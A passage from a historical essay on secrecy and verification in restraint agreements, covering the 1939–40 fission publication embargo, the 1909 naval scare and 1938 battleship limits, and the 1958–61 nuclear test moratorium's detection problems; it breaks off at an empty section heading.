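- He and his colleagues thought that a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all, and that industrial nuclear power would come much sooner.
- They needed money to develop that power, which would be harder to raise if others published first.
- They did not think that manuscripts circulating in four countries could be kept from German and Soviet scientists, who in any case surely understood the importance of chain reactions.
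- They could hardly believe that every laboratory would keep to such an unusual pact. As far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringe of Columbia's physics department were behind it.

The last of these was partly bad luck. Fermi had by then agreed to delay his own papers, and Bohr had drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to wait, but neither wrote to Joliot about the scheme. A letter from either might have made the scheme more believable. Monitoring was a smaller problem, because anyone who broke the pact would have done so in print. The French expected others to break it before they had evidence that anyone had, and the news about Roberts fitted that expectation.

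At Columbia the decision lay with George Pegram, the head of the physics department, who also chose to publish. Szilard had told the physicist Maurice Goldhaber, at Illinois, about Columbia's results and sworn him to secrecy. When Rabi visited Illinois and found that Goldhaber knew about the results, he wrongly concluded that they had leaked. According to Szilard's reminiscences, Pegram later gave this supposed leak as his reason for publishing. Weart puts more weight on the French refusal and on Pegram not knowing how many others had agreed.

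On 7 April 1939 the French sent *Nature* their estimate of ν, the average number of neutrons released per fission, as between three and four. The true figure is about 2.5, so their estimate made a chain reaction look easier than it was. *Nature* published the paper on 22 April, and governments reacted within days. In Germany, the physicist Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, which held a conference on 29 April and set out to secure all the uranium in the country. Two chemists in Hamburg, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, wrote separately to the War Office about a possible explosive. In Britain, George Thomson alerted his government, which began asking about Belgium's uranium on 26 April. Badash and colleagues write that by the time war broke out, Germany was the only country with a military office devoted solely to fission.

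Weart concludes that the pact nearly succeeded and that it "failed disastrously". It does seem to have come close, but whether its failure was disastrous depends on how long German physicists would have needed to measure ν themselves. They had discovered fission, and once it was known, several laboratories had found the neutrons within weeks of each other. The pact might have delayed a German programme by some months, but it probably could not have prevented one.

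The pact also did not include Germany, the rival its members feared, and it left every laboratory free to continue its experiments. It was an agreement among friendly scientists to keep information from a third party, so its failure in April 1939 provides little evidence about whether hostile governments can hold back from building a weapon.

### The censorship that worked

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. Those in the United States and the Soviet Union, both still neutral, kept publishing almost as before. Szilard began by holding back his own work. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* a paper arguing that a reactor of uranium and graphite would probably work, and asked the editor not to print it yet. He and Albert Einstein warned the White House that the paper would appear unless the government took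 an interest. The government's uranium committee met in April but would not organise any censorship. An admiral at the meeting suggested that the scientists do it themselves.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed a system for reviewing papers before publication. Smyth dates the proposal to an April 1940 meeting at the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences. Weart puts it around the beginning of June, which may be when Breit began writing to journal editors. The council set up a Reference Committee to cover every field of possible military interest, and Breit led its subcommittee on uranium. Editors who were unsure about a paper sent it to Breit or to the committee's chairman. Breit usually circulated it to his subcommittee, which included Pegram and Szilard's friend Eugene Wigner, and then told the editor whether to print it. No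 law required anyone to take part. Weart says the government had no role either, though Lyman Briggs, who chaired the government's uranium committee, sat on Breit's subcommittee.

Breit succeeded partly because his task was easier than Szilard's. He needed the cooperation of journal editors in only one country, and he could write to them on behalf of a respected institution. He also addressed the problem of credit by promising that withheld papers would eventually appear with their original dates and a tribute to the authors' public spirit. (Szilard had suggested extra pay for young physicists who had not yet made their names.) The war had also changed people's minds. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the cyclotron laboratory at Berkeley, wrote to Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but that the country was now "in many respects essentially on a war basis".

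Smyth calls the arrangement very successful but gives no total for the papers it stopped. The number soon fell to almost nothing anyway, because most physicists had left for war work. The most important known cases, several of them from before Breit's system was running, are these:

| Result | Date | Why it mattered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard's reactor calculations | February 1940 | A uranium-graphite reactor looked feasible | Szilard asked the journal to wait |
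| Herbert Anderson's thesis on how uranium absorbs neutrons | April 1940 | It bore on reactor design | Anderson held it back, already in proof |
| Anderson and Fermi's measurement of carbon | Spring 1940 | Carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite could be used in a reactor | Pegram asked Fermi to keep it secret |
| Louis Turner's paper on uranium-238 | May 1940 | A reactor would make a new element, later named plutonium, that might serve as an explosive | Turner asked the journal to wait |
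| Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson's discovery of neptunium | June 1940 | It was the first step towards plutonium | The *Physical Review* printed it |
| Two letters on the discovery of plutonium | After December 1940 | They reported the new element itself | Details stayed secret until after the war |

The last case comes from Bernstein, in *Secrets*, and the others from Weart and Szilard.

McMillan and Abelson were studying elements heavier than uranium and had not connected them with fission, so they published their neptunium paper on 15 June. Turner had made the connection, and only weeks earlier he had agreed to hold back his own paper. Scientists as far away as Britain protested against the neptunium paper, and the outcry helped Breit. A voluntary system like his depends on authors or editors recognising a dangerous result, and in a new field they may not.

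Fermi's measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons was probably the most valuable secret of 1940. Reactors need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. German physicists made their own measurement of carbon, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many, and turned to heavy water, which was extremely scarce. They might have noticed the error if Fermi had published his value. He nearly did, and he lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping it secret.

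### Did secrecy rise because the bomb was closer?

Some decisions about secrecy depended more on the physics than on the war, which is the obvious rival explanation. European physicists did go quiet when the war began, and Breit won over the American editors while the German army was overrunning France. But in June 1939 Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Birmingham, hesitated over publishing a paper on critical mass, the amount of material that a chain reaction needs. He went ahead because he thought a chain reaction in ordinary uranium very unlikely, and separating enough of the rare isotope uranium-235 hardly practical. In the spring of 1940 he and Otto Frisch calculated that a few kilograms of uranium-235 would make a bomb, and they reported this in a secret memorandum. Britain was at war by then, but Peierls had already weighed the danger of publication in peacetime, and had based his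 decision on how near a bomb seemed.

Pegram similarly let Columbia publish in April 1939, when a chain reaction looked barely possible, but asked for secrecy a year later, when the carbon measurement made one look likely. Fermi saw the same measurement and still wanted to publish. On balance, the case supports the first part of the pessimistic argument, that concealment increases as a capability gets closer. However, the war makes it impossible to say how much of the increase was due to progress in the physics.

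American secrecy also began well before the United States had much of a programme to hide. The army and navy had provided $6,000 by early 1940, and the first contract under the new National Defense Research Committee, for $40,000, came that November. By November 1941, Smyth reports, the approved uranium projects totalled about $300,000, while the main radar laboratory had a budget of several million. The government did not decide on a major expansion until December 1941. A foreign reader who concluded from the missing papers that the United States was building a bomb would have been wrong in the summer of 1940 and right in 1942, although the journals looked much the same at both times.

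### Soviet readers

The silence in physics journals was easy to notice. TIME reported during the war that the National Academy of Sciences had announced "voluntary censorship" of all American scientific publications, and that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one. The missing uranium papers were weaker evidence of a bomb because the publicly announced censorship covered every field of military interest and many physicists had gone to work on other weapons.

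In May 1942 Soviet military intelligence asked the Academy of Sciences whether anyone could make practical use of nuclear energy. Vitaly Khlopin, who chaired the Academy's uranium commission, replied that military use during the current war was very unlikely. *Атомная эра* ("The Atomic Era"), a history based on the Academy's archive, quotes him as adding that foreign publications on the subject had almost stopped over the past year, which he considered the only reason to think that other countries took the work seriously and were doing it in secret.

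Georgy Flerov, a 28-year-old physicist in military service, noticed the same gap and took the missing papers as a sign that the West had begun secret work on nuclear weapons. He had already travelled to Kazan in late 1941 to urge his former colleagues to work on a bomb, but they had received him coolly. In the spring and summer of 1942 he wrote to Stalin, Stalin's secretary and Sergei Kaftanov, the official in charge of applying science to the war.

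Flerov was back at work at his institute by August 1942, according to Дьяков and Гуревич's history of the institute, *Участие в атомном проекте СССР* (2013). In the popular version, such as Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he saw the gap, wrote to Stalin, and returned from the front in 1943, after spies had confirmed his suspicion. The 2013 history also says that it is still unclear what happened to the originals of his letters. One did reach Kaftanov, who later recalled that the letter and material from military intelligence led him and the physicist Abram Ioffe to propose a research centre on atomic weapons. Stalin signed an order to resume uranium research on 28 September 1942. Kaftanov's account appeared in print only in 1985, so it is not strong evidence of how much the letter and the intelligence each mattered.

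Soviet spies had supplied much better information almost a year earlier. In October 1941 an agent in London passed on the report of the MAUD committee, a group of British physicists who had concluded that about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would make a bomb, and that one could be ready within a few years. According to the historian David Holloway in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Moscow did nothing, partly because the German army was approaching the city, and partly because Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected that the British had planted the report. Stalin later received separate intelligence about German work on a bomb. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, also write that secret reports about British and American work aroused the Kremlin's interest.

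Espionage probably mattered more than the journals. The missing papers suggested that other countries were interested in a bomb, but the MAUD report explained why one was feasible and roughly what it would take. Khlopin's reply shows that suspicion was not enough, since he suspected secret work abroad but still did not expect a bomb in time for the war. But a doubtful official could check the journals without having to trust a spy. That may have helped Flerov make his case to Kaftanov, though there is no sign that it changed Beria's mind.

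Neither the silence nor the intelligence reports led to a large Soviet effort at first. Stalin's order asked for a report by April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible, and Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that the project became a crash programme only after Hiroshima. The order did not end any restraint between states, because the Soviet Union, Germany and the Western powers had never agreed to hold back. At most, the silence helped start a Soviet programme that intelligence reports might well have started anyway.

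### German readers

American physicists noticed in late 1939 that German papers on fission were becoming scarcer. By April 1940 they had also heard that a large part of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin had been given over to uranium research. Their suspicion that Germany had a uranium programme was correct, though the programme never came close to producing a bomb.

It is much less clear whether German physicists read the American silence in the same way. According to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, Werner Heisenberg, the best known of them, later said that worry about an American bomb had changed the Nazi government's attitude to nuclear physics. But that worry could have come from spies, newspapers or the physicists' own requests for money. Weart discusses how secrecy affected the German programme but mentions no German counterpart to Flerov.

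Heisenberg's reaction in August 1945 suggests that he, at least, had drawn no firm conclusion. He was a prisoner in an English country house, where the British had hidden microphones, when the BBC reported the bombing of Hiroshima. At first he did not believe it was an atomic bomb and supposed that some dilettante had fooled the Americans. He may have known they were working on uranium and assumed they were no further along than he was.

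## Battleship building in 1909 and 1938

Before each world war, naval staffs had to judge whether a rival was building more than it admitted. In 1909 Britain ordered eight battleships after its naval leaders concluded, largely wrongly, that Germany was secretly speeding up its own programme. In 1938 Britain, France and the United States raised the size limit they had set for their battleships because they suspected Japan of building larger ones. Their suspicion was correct, but they badly underestimated how much larger the Japanese ships were.

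### A timetable anyone could read

Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906. The ship made older battleships nearly obsolete, and navies began to measure their strength in ships of the new type, known as dreadnoughts. Britain then trimmed its building programme, partly in the hope that Germany would follow, but Germany did not. Its 1908 budget paid for three battleships and a battlecruiser (a faster ship with similar guns), while Britain ordered only two dreadnoughts that year. British governments could tolerate this because the German Fleet Laws set out a public timetable for construction and British yards had always been able to outbuild any rival that tried to catch up.

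In the autumn of 1908 the Admiralty, which ran the British navy, began to hear that German shipyards had already received ship orders not due until the following April and were collecting materials for them. Seligmann reconstructs these reports from the archives in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* (2010). British officials feared that the early start would allow the yards to finish the ships early. The table compares their forecasts for the spring of 1912 with the number of ships Germany had by then.

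| Dreadnoughts and battlecruisers, spring 1912 | Ships |
|---|---|
| Germany, under its published timetable | 13 |
| Germany, if it was speeding up | 17 |
| Germany, if it sped up again the next year | 21 |
| Britain, expected | 18 |
| Germany, actual | 10 |

Germany was ordering four ships a year, so the forecasts of 13, 17 and 21 ships were each one year's orders apart. Under the highest forecast, Germany would have three more ships than Britain, whose policy was to outnumber the next two navies combined.

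The cabinet split. David Lloyd George, the chancellor, dismissed the evidence as "contractors' gossip", and Winston Churchill also opposed a large programme. The admirals on the Admiralty's board let it be known they would resign together if the government ignored their warnings. Crowds and newspapers took up the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait", and after months of argument the government ordered eight ships.

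### Early orders and closed yards

The reports of early orders were true. In March 1909 Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German navy office, admitted to the Reichstag that he had promised two contracts the previous autumn. One was for the battleship *Oldenburg*, at the Schichau yard in Danzig, and the other was for the battlecruiser *Goeben*, at Blohm & Voss in Hamburg. He said he had wanted a better price and that the builders would get no money until parliament approved it. The navy still expected the ships 36 months after the official contract date of 1 April 1909. If Schichau had begun early to avoid laying off workers, it had done so on its own initiative.

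London had heard much the same explanation at the start. Philip Dumas, the British naval attaché in Berlin until July 1908, later wrote that in early August he had told the Admiralty that German yards were starting ships early to have work during a trade depression. He wrote this after the scare, which is a reason for caution. But ten days after that conversation, Admiral John Fisher, the navy's professional head, told Reginald McKenna, the minister for the navy, of a report that Germany would start an extra dreadnought because its dockyards were short of work. The early orders also soon became public, when the Berlin newspaper *Berliner Tageblatt* reported them on 13 October.

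Britain had lost access to some of the German yards. It had no secret service until the end of 1909, and its navy's budget for secret work was £500 a year, so it depended on newspapers, German parliamentary debates and visits by its attachés. These visits had once been easy. In September 1905 the attaché Reginald Allenby reported that he had been round all the German yards within 15 months. Krupp, which made the German navy's guns and armour at Essen, let Allenby in that year and Dumas in 1906 and 1907. Dumas's successor, Herbert Heath, toured Kiel and Hamburg in August 1908, but when he applied to visit Schichau that month he received a blanket refusal. He received another in early 1909, by which time several of the most important yards had shut him out. Heath was sure that the Germans were hiding a half-built battleship from him.

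The Admiralty then turned to Sir Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer who ran the gun and shipbuilding business of Vickers, a large arms firm. In late February 1909 Blohm & Voss let Dawson into the commercial part of its yard, from which he could see the rest. He found no warships beyond those the Admiralty knew about, though the workshop that prepared steel plates seemed too busy for the yard's existing orders. Schichau would not admit him without a written order from the navy minister. Dawson walked out onto the ice in front of the yard and saw that work had begun on the keel of a large battleship, on a slipway a small cruiser had just left.

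The closed gates did not hide the ship, but they kept Heath from seeing how fast the work was going, which was what the Admiralty most needed to know.

### How true reports produced a false forecast

The Admiralty believed that Germany had ordered and started ships early and would finish them early. It had excellent evidence for the first two claims, but only the finishing date affected the balance of power in 1912.

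More evidence kept arriving, nearly all of it about whether Germany had started building early. Dawson reported that Krupp was buying 1,020 tons of nickel, an ingredient of armour and heavy guns, for the second half of 1909, about as much as the main British arms firms together used in a year. An Argentine commission that had toured the German yards told the Admiralty about a battleship that was four months into construction a month before its official order. It had also seen about a hundred large naval guns nearing completion at Essen. A navy in a hurry would produce such signs, but so would shipyards trying to keep their workers and an arms firm supplying four large warships a year under a public programme. In the terms of the repeated game, the likelihood ratio of these reports was high for whether Germany had started early but not far above 1 for whether it would finish early.

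The Admiralty relied on estimates of German industrial capacity to predict when the ships would be finished. The slowest part of building a dreadnought was making the heavy guns and their turrets, so Krupp's capacity mattered more than the shipyards'. Dumas had learned at Essen in 1907 of two new workshops, each with 22,000 square metres of floor. In July 1908 Captain Edmond Slade, the director of naval intelligence, concluded that Germany would soon be able to lay down eight or nine battleships a year and finish them in two and a half to three years. An Admiralty paper had put Britain's own maximum at six a year. By October Slade was treating Germany's capacity as its plan, writing in his diary that Germany intended to lay down eight ships by the end of the next year.

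German yards actually took 36 to 40 months to build a large warship. The navy kept changing designs during construction and inspected parts late, and Krupp and its partner at Dillingen, which made almost all the armour, rarely delivered on time. Neither the *Oldenburg* nor the *Goeben* entered service early. The attachés had seen the impressive workshops but knew little of the delays, so their visits had made Germany look more dangerous than it was. Inspectors who see only a rival's strongest industries may come home more worried.

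Seligmann considers the mistake understandable. That seems fair about the building times, because Germany had not yet finished a dreadnought and the Admiralty had no record to check its estimates against. The assumption that Germany would use all its capacity is harder to excuse, because it was based on little except distrust.

Tirpitz had earned some of that distrust. He had always denied ordering ships ahead of the timetable, so when the early orders came to light, British officials stopped believing what he told them about completion dates. Fisher wrote to the King's assistant private secretary that "we must have a large margin against lying". The two early contracts had little military effect, but they discredited the timetable, which had been Britain's main source of reassurance. Gerald Spicer, a Foreign Office clerk, argued in 1910 that what the Germans could do if the need arose mattered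 more than what they said they had done or would do. Evidence of compliance cannot reassure a government that reasons this way, because a rival that is holding back still has the factories to build more ships.

### Who gained from the alarm

Several groups in Britain wanted more battleships whatever Germany was doing. The Conservative opposition, then called Unionists, demanded eight at once. Charles Trevelyan, a junior minister in the Liberal government, spoke of a near panic "stimulated by exaggeration", according to a March 1909 report in Papers Past, an archive of New Zealand newspapers. In an article held there under the title *The Naval Scare of 1909*, the *Economist* wrote of the arms trade in 1912 that an annual panic had become "an element of success".

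The best-known informant was H. H. Mulliner, manager of the Coventry Ordnance Works, who had warned the government in 1906 that Krupp was expanding. The Admiralty knew that his firm would profit from a larger navy, and Captain Henry Jackson, the Controller of the Navy, asked for confirmation "from an unprejudiced source". Yet the Admiralty trusted reports from Dawson, who helped to run a firm that would profit just as much. Seligmann presumes that it trusted Dawson because of his years in the navy.

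The navy gained most, so some historians suspect that it used the German threat to win a larger budget. Seligmann makes a strong case that its leaders believed what they said. McKenna had become minister because the prime minister wanted somebody sceptical of naval spending, yet he risked his career by demanding eight ships. One admiral explained the forecast of 17 German ships in a private letter to a colleague, whom he had no reason to mislead. A handbook the navy printed for its officers in January 1913, long after the scare, still listed the early contracts as fact. But sincere officials can still accept a convenient conclusion too easily, and no one in the Admiralty had much to gain by finding the innocent explanation.

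False suspicion probably accounts for at most four of the eight ships. Germany was openly building twice as many dreadnoughts as Britain in 1908, so Britain would have had to build more in any case, and even ministers who doubted the scare were prepared to order four. Only Britain had been holding back, so the scare did not end a mutual agreement.

### The rules of 1936

After the First World War the naval powers did agree to limits. The Washington treaty of 1922 limited battleships to 35,000 tons each and set national totals that gave Japan a smaller fleet than Britain or the United States. A 1930 treaty kept Japan in an inferior position. Admiral Osami Nagano, who led Japan's delegation to the next round of talks, said the inferior ratio was "so detrimental to our national prestige" that it would cause lasting discontent (New Zealand Herald, *Japan's Naval Threat*, 1938). Japan gave notice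 in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and it walked out of the new talks in London in January 1936.

Britain, France and the United States continued without Japan and signed a treaty in March 1936. The treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, set no national totals, which had been the main source of dispute, but kept the limit of 35,000 tons for each battleship. It also limited guns to a calibre of 14 inches, or 16 inches if any signatory of the 1922 treaty had not accepted the lower figure by April 1937.

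The treaty relied on advance notice instead of inspection. In the first four months of every year, each government had to tell the others its building programme. At least four months before laying a keel, it had to give the ship's displacement, dimensions, engine power, speed and guns. It had to report these details again within a month of the ship's completion. The information stayed confidential until the government that supplied it chose to publish it. Attachés could compare each declaration with what they saw in the yards.

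Japan was outside these rules, so the treaty needed a way to respond to Japanese ships that exceeded its limits. Under Article 25, the escalator clause, if an outside power authorised, built or acquired an oversized ship, any member could exceed the limits as far as it thought its security required. That member had to tell the others what it planned and why. They would then consult for three months and try to keep the departures small. Members still had to share a ship's details before laying its keel. The clause let members relax their restraint without abandoning it, as the cartel in Rotemberg and Saloner's model does when it lowers its price in a boom. It did not specify how good the evidence of an oversized ship had to be.

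### Asking Japan

Japan was already planning to break the limits by a wide margin. Its naval designers prepared 24 battleship designs of 49,000 to 68,000 tons in 1934 and 1935, according to Navypedia, and by October 1935 they had settled on nine guns of 460 millimetres, or 18.1 inches. They reasoned that American battleships had to fit through the Panama Canal's locks, so Japan could offset its smaller numbers with ships too powerful for any American vessel of that size to match. In December 1936, Britain was still hoping for a "semi-official" Japanese assurance that no guns larger than 14 inches were planned, according to the U.S. State Department's *The Acting Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*. Japan laid down the *Yamato* at Kure in November 1937 and her sister ship, the *Musashi*, at Nagasaki the following March, and hid both hulls behind screens.

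On 5 February 1938 Britain, France and the United States each sent Japan a note. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, explained to parliament that there had been "persistent and cumulative reports" of Japanese ships above the treaty limits (Hansard, 1938). Unless Japan gave explicit assurances that the reports were unfounded, the three countries would consider themselves free to exceed the limits too.

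Japan refused a week later. The Press Association's *Details Refused* summarises its reply. Japan objected that the notes treated it as if it were violating a treaty it had never signed. It repeated that it would discuss limits on the size of fleets but not limits on ships alone. It added that its navy was smaller than Britain's or America's and that it could not risk disclosing its plans. It also saw no logic in assuming that it was building oversized ships just because it would not provide information.

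The point about logic was a good one, although Japan was in fact building such ships. A government that considered the questions an insult might well have refused to answer them even if its battleships were within the size limits. Suppose the reports alone had made Washington 80 per cent sure that the ships were too large. If Japan was certain to refuse when its ships were too large, and had a two-in-three chance of refusing when they were not, the refusal should have made Washington only 86 per cent sure, so nearly all the justified suspicion would still have come from the reports.

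*The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State*, a telegram from Herschel Johnson, the American chargé d'affaires in London, that reached Washington on 1 March, describes one more chance to settle the matter. The Japanese ambassador had called at the Foreign Office on his own initiative and asked what assurances would be enough. British officials replied that Japan would have to state that it was not building any ships outside the limits and had no present intention of doing so, give maximum tonnages and gun sizes, and warn of any change. The figures could stay confidential, and officials saw no objection to giving Japan similar information in return. These terms would have met most of the objections that an honest but secretive government could raise, so Japan's answer to them would have been more informative than its public refusal. The approach led to no agreement,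 and Japan could not have given such assurances truthfully.

The three governments disagreed about what they knew. The French representative in London said that his government could not establish with certainty that Japan was building battleships above 35,000 tons. France also had reason for caution, as it feared the consequences of a new race in larger ships. In *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, Cordell Hull, the American secretary of state, also admitted on 8 March that there was "no completely convincing evidence". He thought that Japan's refusal to give information in itself affected American security. He would have preferred to act under Article 26, which covered general changes of circumstance, although its wording released members only from their declared building programmes.

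Hull soon gave way on the choice of article and offered a different justification. In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, he proposed telling the other members that Japan's refusal left them "no alternative" but to accept the reports. The British note invoking the clause, which Papers Past preserves in part, used similar language. This moved the burden of proof onto Japan. The policy was reasonable because raising the limit did little harm if the reports were wrong, while observing the old one could have been harmful if they were right. But Hull presented this decision about risk as a finding that the reports were true.

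They still had to choose a new limit. *Size of Battleships*, an April 1938 report in Papers Past, says Britain wanted a maximum of 42,000 tons because it worried about European navies, while the United States wanted no maximum because it did not know what Japan was building. On 30 June the three signed a protocol that raised the limit to 45,000 tons (U.S. State Department, *Protocol signed June 30, 1938*). The following March, President Roosevelt approved two battleships of that size, which the Press Association's *Reply to Japan* presented as an answer to foreign ships above 35,000 tons.

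### Estimates that got worse

The *Yamato* displaced about 62,000 tons by the treaty's measure, some 17,000 tons more than even the new limit allowed. An essay on NavWeaps, drawing on the historian John Prados, traces what foreign observers thought at different dates. Warshipsresearch's *Japan intended to launch two battleships in 1941* (2024) adds an American attaché's report from just before the war in the Pacific.

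| Date | Source | Estimated tonnage | Estimated main guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1936 | American attaché in Tokyo | Designs of 45,000–55,000 | Not given |
| Around January 1938 | British, French and German attachés | 45,000 | Twelve 16-inch |
| Around January 1938 | Italian attaché | 46,000, perhaps rising to 50,000 | Twelve 16-inch |
| Around January 1938 | Soviet attaché | Barely above 35,000 | Twelve 16-inch |
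| November 1941 | American attaché in Tokyo | 40,000 | Nine 16-inch |
| October 1942 | US naval intelligence | 35,000 | Nine 16-inch |
| February 1944 | US analysts with an aerial photograph | At least 60,000 | Nine 18-inch |
| August 1944 | US naval intelligence bulletin | 40,000 | Larger guns unlikely |
| Actual | | About 62,000 | Nine 18.1-inch |

American estimates of the size became less accurate for six years after 1936, partly because of Japanese deception. From the beginning of the project, the Japanese navy called the 46-centimetre gun a "special type 40 cm". In 1943, an intercepted message with that name helped persuade the Americans that the ships had 16-inch guns. The analysts who saw the photograph in February 1944 worked out the right answer, but ship-design experts then argued that such a vessel would be impractical to dock, navigate and propel. In June 1944, a prisoner who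 had been Admiral Yamamoto's clerk revealed the deception by repeating Japanese sailors' jokes about the name. Two months later, the official bulletin still rejected the conclusion that the guns were larger than 16 inches.

Pyke (2016), in *Blinded by the Rising Sun*, blames such errors mainly on Japanese secrecy, which made American officers rely on preconceptions and assume that Japan would build as they would. However, he rates American assessments of the Japanese navy as mediocre throughout the interwar period, rather than as good work ruined by secrecy. He also finds that American officers correctly judged Japan's industry too weak for a long war, which mattered more than the size of its guns. The super-battleships were not decisive either. American aircraft sank the *Musashi* in 1944 and the *Yamato* in 1945.

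Espionage was enough to show that Japan was probably exceeding 35,000 tons, which was all the escalator clause required. But the three governments also needed to know by how much to choose a new limit, and espionage could not show that. The estimates therefore complicate Coe and Vaynman's view that espionage was enough to police battleship limits.

Missing information led to opposite errors in the two cases. In 1909 the Admiralty saw large factories and early work on two ships, and assumed hostile intentions. American experts during the war relied on their own ideas of what a sensible navy would build. Secrecy can therefore make a rival either too fearful or too calm. The second error is particularly likely when the secret project is something the rival's own engineers would not attempt.

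### Was a breakthrough near?

By 1908 every large navy was building dreadnoughts, which Britain had introduced, so Germany was not close to any new capability. The Admiralty feared a German advantage in numbers. Schichau first turned Heath away in August, before Tirpitz promised it the contract that autumn, although rumours of early building were already circulating in Berlin. The yard may have been hiding its preparations, but German officials had other possible motives for secrecy. Many Germans feared a British attack, according to 1914-1918-online, and Tirpitz had promised contracts before parliament had voted the money. The case is therefore weak evidence that secrecy rises near a breakthrough. It is better evidence that a small concealment can do great harm when a rival already fears falling behind.

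In Japan, secrecy did increase as the navy gained a new capability. Pyke recounts that in the 1920s the navy ministry fully answered the American attaché's letters about its air service, and one Japanese officer offered to exchange photographs of every ship and aircraft in service. By 1937 secrecy was extreme. But it covered army and navy aircraft as well as battleships, and it tightened most after the war with China began that year, so the *Yamato* cannot explain all of it. The false name for the ship's guns is better evidence of a link between the new capability and secrecy, because the navy adopted it at the start of the project to protect that particular advantage.

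Japan had given up its political commitment to the treaty limits before most of this secrecy began. Its navy was designing battleships far above the limit in the year Japan announced it would leave the Washington treaty, and wanting such ships may have been one reason it left. Japan left openly, giving the two years' notice the treaty required. Secrecy helped the navy keep the lead that the decision to leave had made possible, but it did not cause that decision.

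## The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–1961

In the autumn of 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons. They had no treaty or inspectors, yet none of them tested again for 34 months. The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing and exploded a bomb two days later, giving far less notice than Japan had given the naval powers.

The halt grew out of separate announcements. At the end of March 1958 the Soviet government declared that it was stopping its tests unilaterally, which put Washington under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records. On 22 August President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October while the three governments negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva. William Ogle, a physicist who had helped to run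 the American tests, writes in his official history, *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985), that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted the date for talks but not the suspension. By his account, Soviet tests continued until 3 November and then stopped as well. In March 1961 John McCloy described the result as "in effect, a test ban with no safeguards" in *Memorandum From the President’s Adviser on Disarmament (McCloy) to President Kennedy*.

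### What monitors could detect

A nuclear test in the atmosphere releases radioactive debris that drifts across borders. Aircraft can collect this debris, which proves that the explosion was nuclear. An underground test leaves most of its debris trapped in the rock and sends out seismic waves, as an earthquake does.

In March 1961 a panel of scientists and officers assessed American monitoring for the new Kennedy administration. Its chairman, James Fisk, in *Letter from Fisk to McCloy, March 2*, reported what the American instruments around the Soviet Union could do. (A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons.)

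| Place of a Soviet explosion | What American monitors could do in early 1961 |
|---|---|
| In the air, up to 10 km | Detect and identify 5 kilotons or more, with 60–90% probability |
| In the air, 10–30 km | Perhaps fail to collect the debris needed for proof |
| Above 30–50 km | Detect almost nothing |
| Under water near the Soviet Union | Detect ½–1 kiloton with 60–90% probability, but not always identify it |
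| Underground | Detect more than 5–10 kilotons with at least 60–90% probability, but never identify it |

The American draft treaty would have added 170 control stations around the world, 21 of them on Soviet territory. Fisk's panel expected the stations to do only about as well as the existing American network at monitoring explosions in the air over the Soviet Union. They would help more with underground explosions, but after six years of building they would still leave unidentified 30 to 60 Soviet earthquakes a year stronger than a 20-kiloton test, and 130 to 180 stronger than a 5-kiloton test. Only inspectors at the site could establish the cause, and the panel could not estimate how often they would succeed.

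Every unidentified earthquake was a possible alarm. In a year with 60 such earthquakes, three secret tests would have raised the total to 63, but the natural number could vary by a factor of two from one year to the next. Washington could therefore have learned almost nothing about secret testing by counting alarms.

### The cavity dispute

In 1958 a working group whose report the State Department has published thought that, under an agreed monitoring system, the Soviet Union could not do much to improve its weapons, except small ones, through secret testing without a high risk of detection. That confidence was undermined early in 1959, when the physicist Albert Latter proposed that a cheat could muffle a bomb by exploding it in a huge underground cavity.

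A bomb packed in rock crushes the rock around it and sends out a strong seismic wave. In a large enough cavity, the hot gas spreads out first and presses on the walls too gently to crush them. In theory, the cavity weakens the seismic signal by a factor of 300, so a 300-kiloton explosion inside it would look like a 1-kiloton explosion packed in rock.

Digging the cavity was the hard part of muffling a test. Fisk's panel thought that existing holes could muffle an explosion of about 3 kilotons. To muffle a 50-kiloton explosion by a factor of about 75, a cheating country would need a spherical cavity 400 feet across and 2,000 feet underground. Digging it and hiding the work would take two to five years, and each test would cost about $7 million if the cavity could be used for three.

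Latter's theory made the absence of detected tests less reassuring, although it was not evidence that anyone had cheated. Suppose an official thought there was a 20 per cent chance that Moscow was testing secretly, and an 80 per cent chance that monitors would detect the testing within a year if it was. A year without a detection should have cut the official's suspicion to about 5 per cent. If testing in cavities reduced the chance of detection to 10 per cent, a year without a detection would have cut it only to about 18 per cent.

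Both sides of the American debate could cite the physics in support. According to Daley, opponents of a test ban made the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and treated any remaining possibility of evasion as reason to reject the ban, while supporters stressed how hard evasion would be to carry out. Ogle quotes Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on Kennedy's staff, on the scientists at Livermore, one of the two American weapons laboratories. Schlesinger observed that they had argued most eloquently that the Soviet Union could easily test in secret cavities, but by the summer of 1961 were the most insistent that underground testing would not be good enough for the United States.

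### What the panels concluded in 1961

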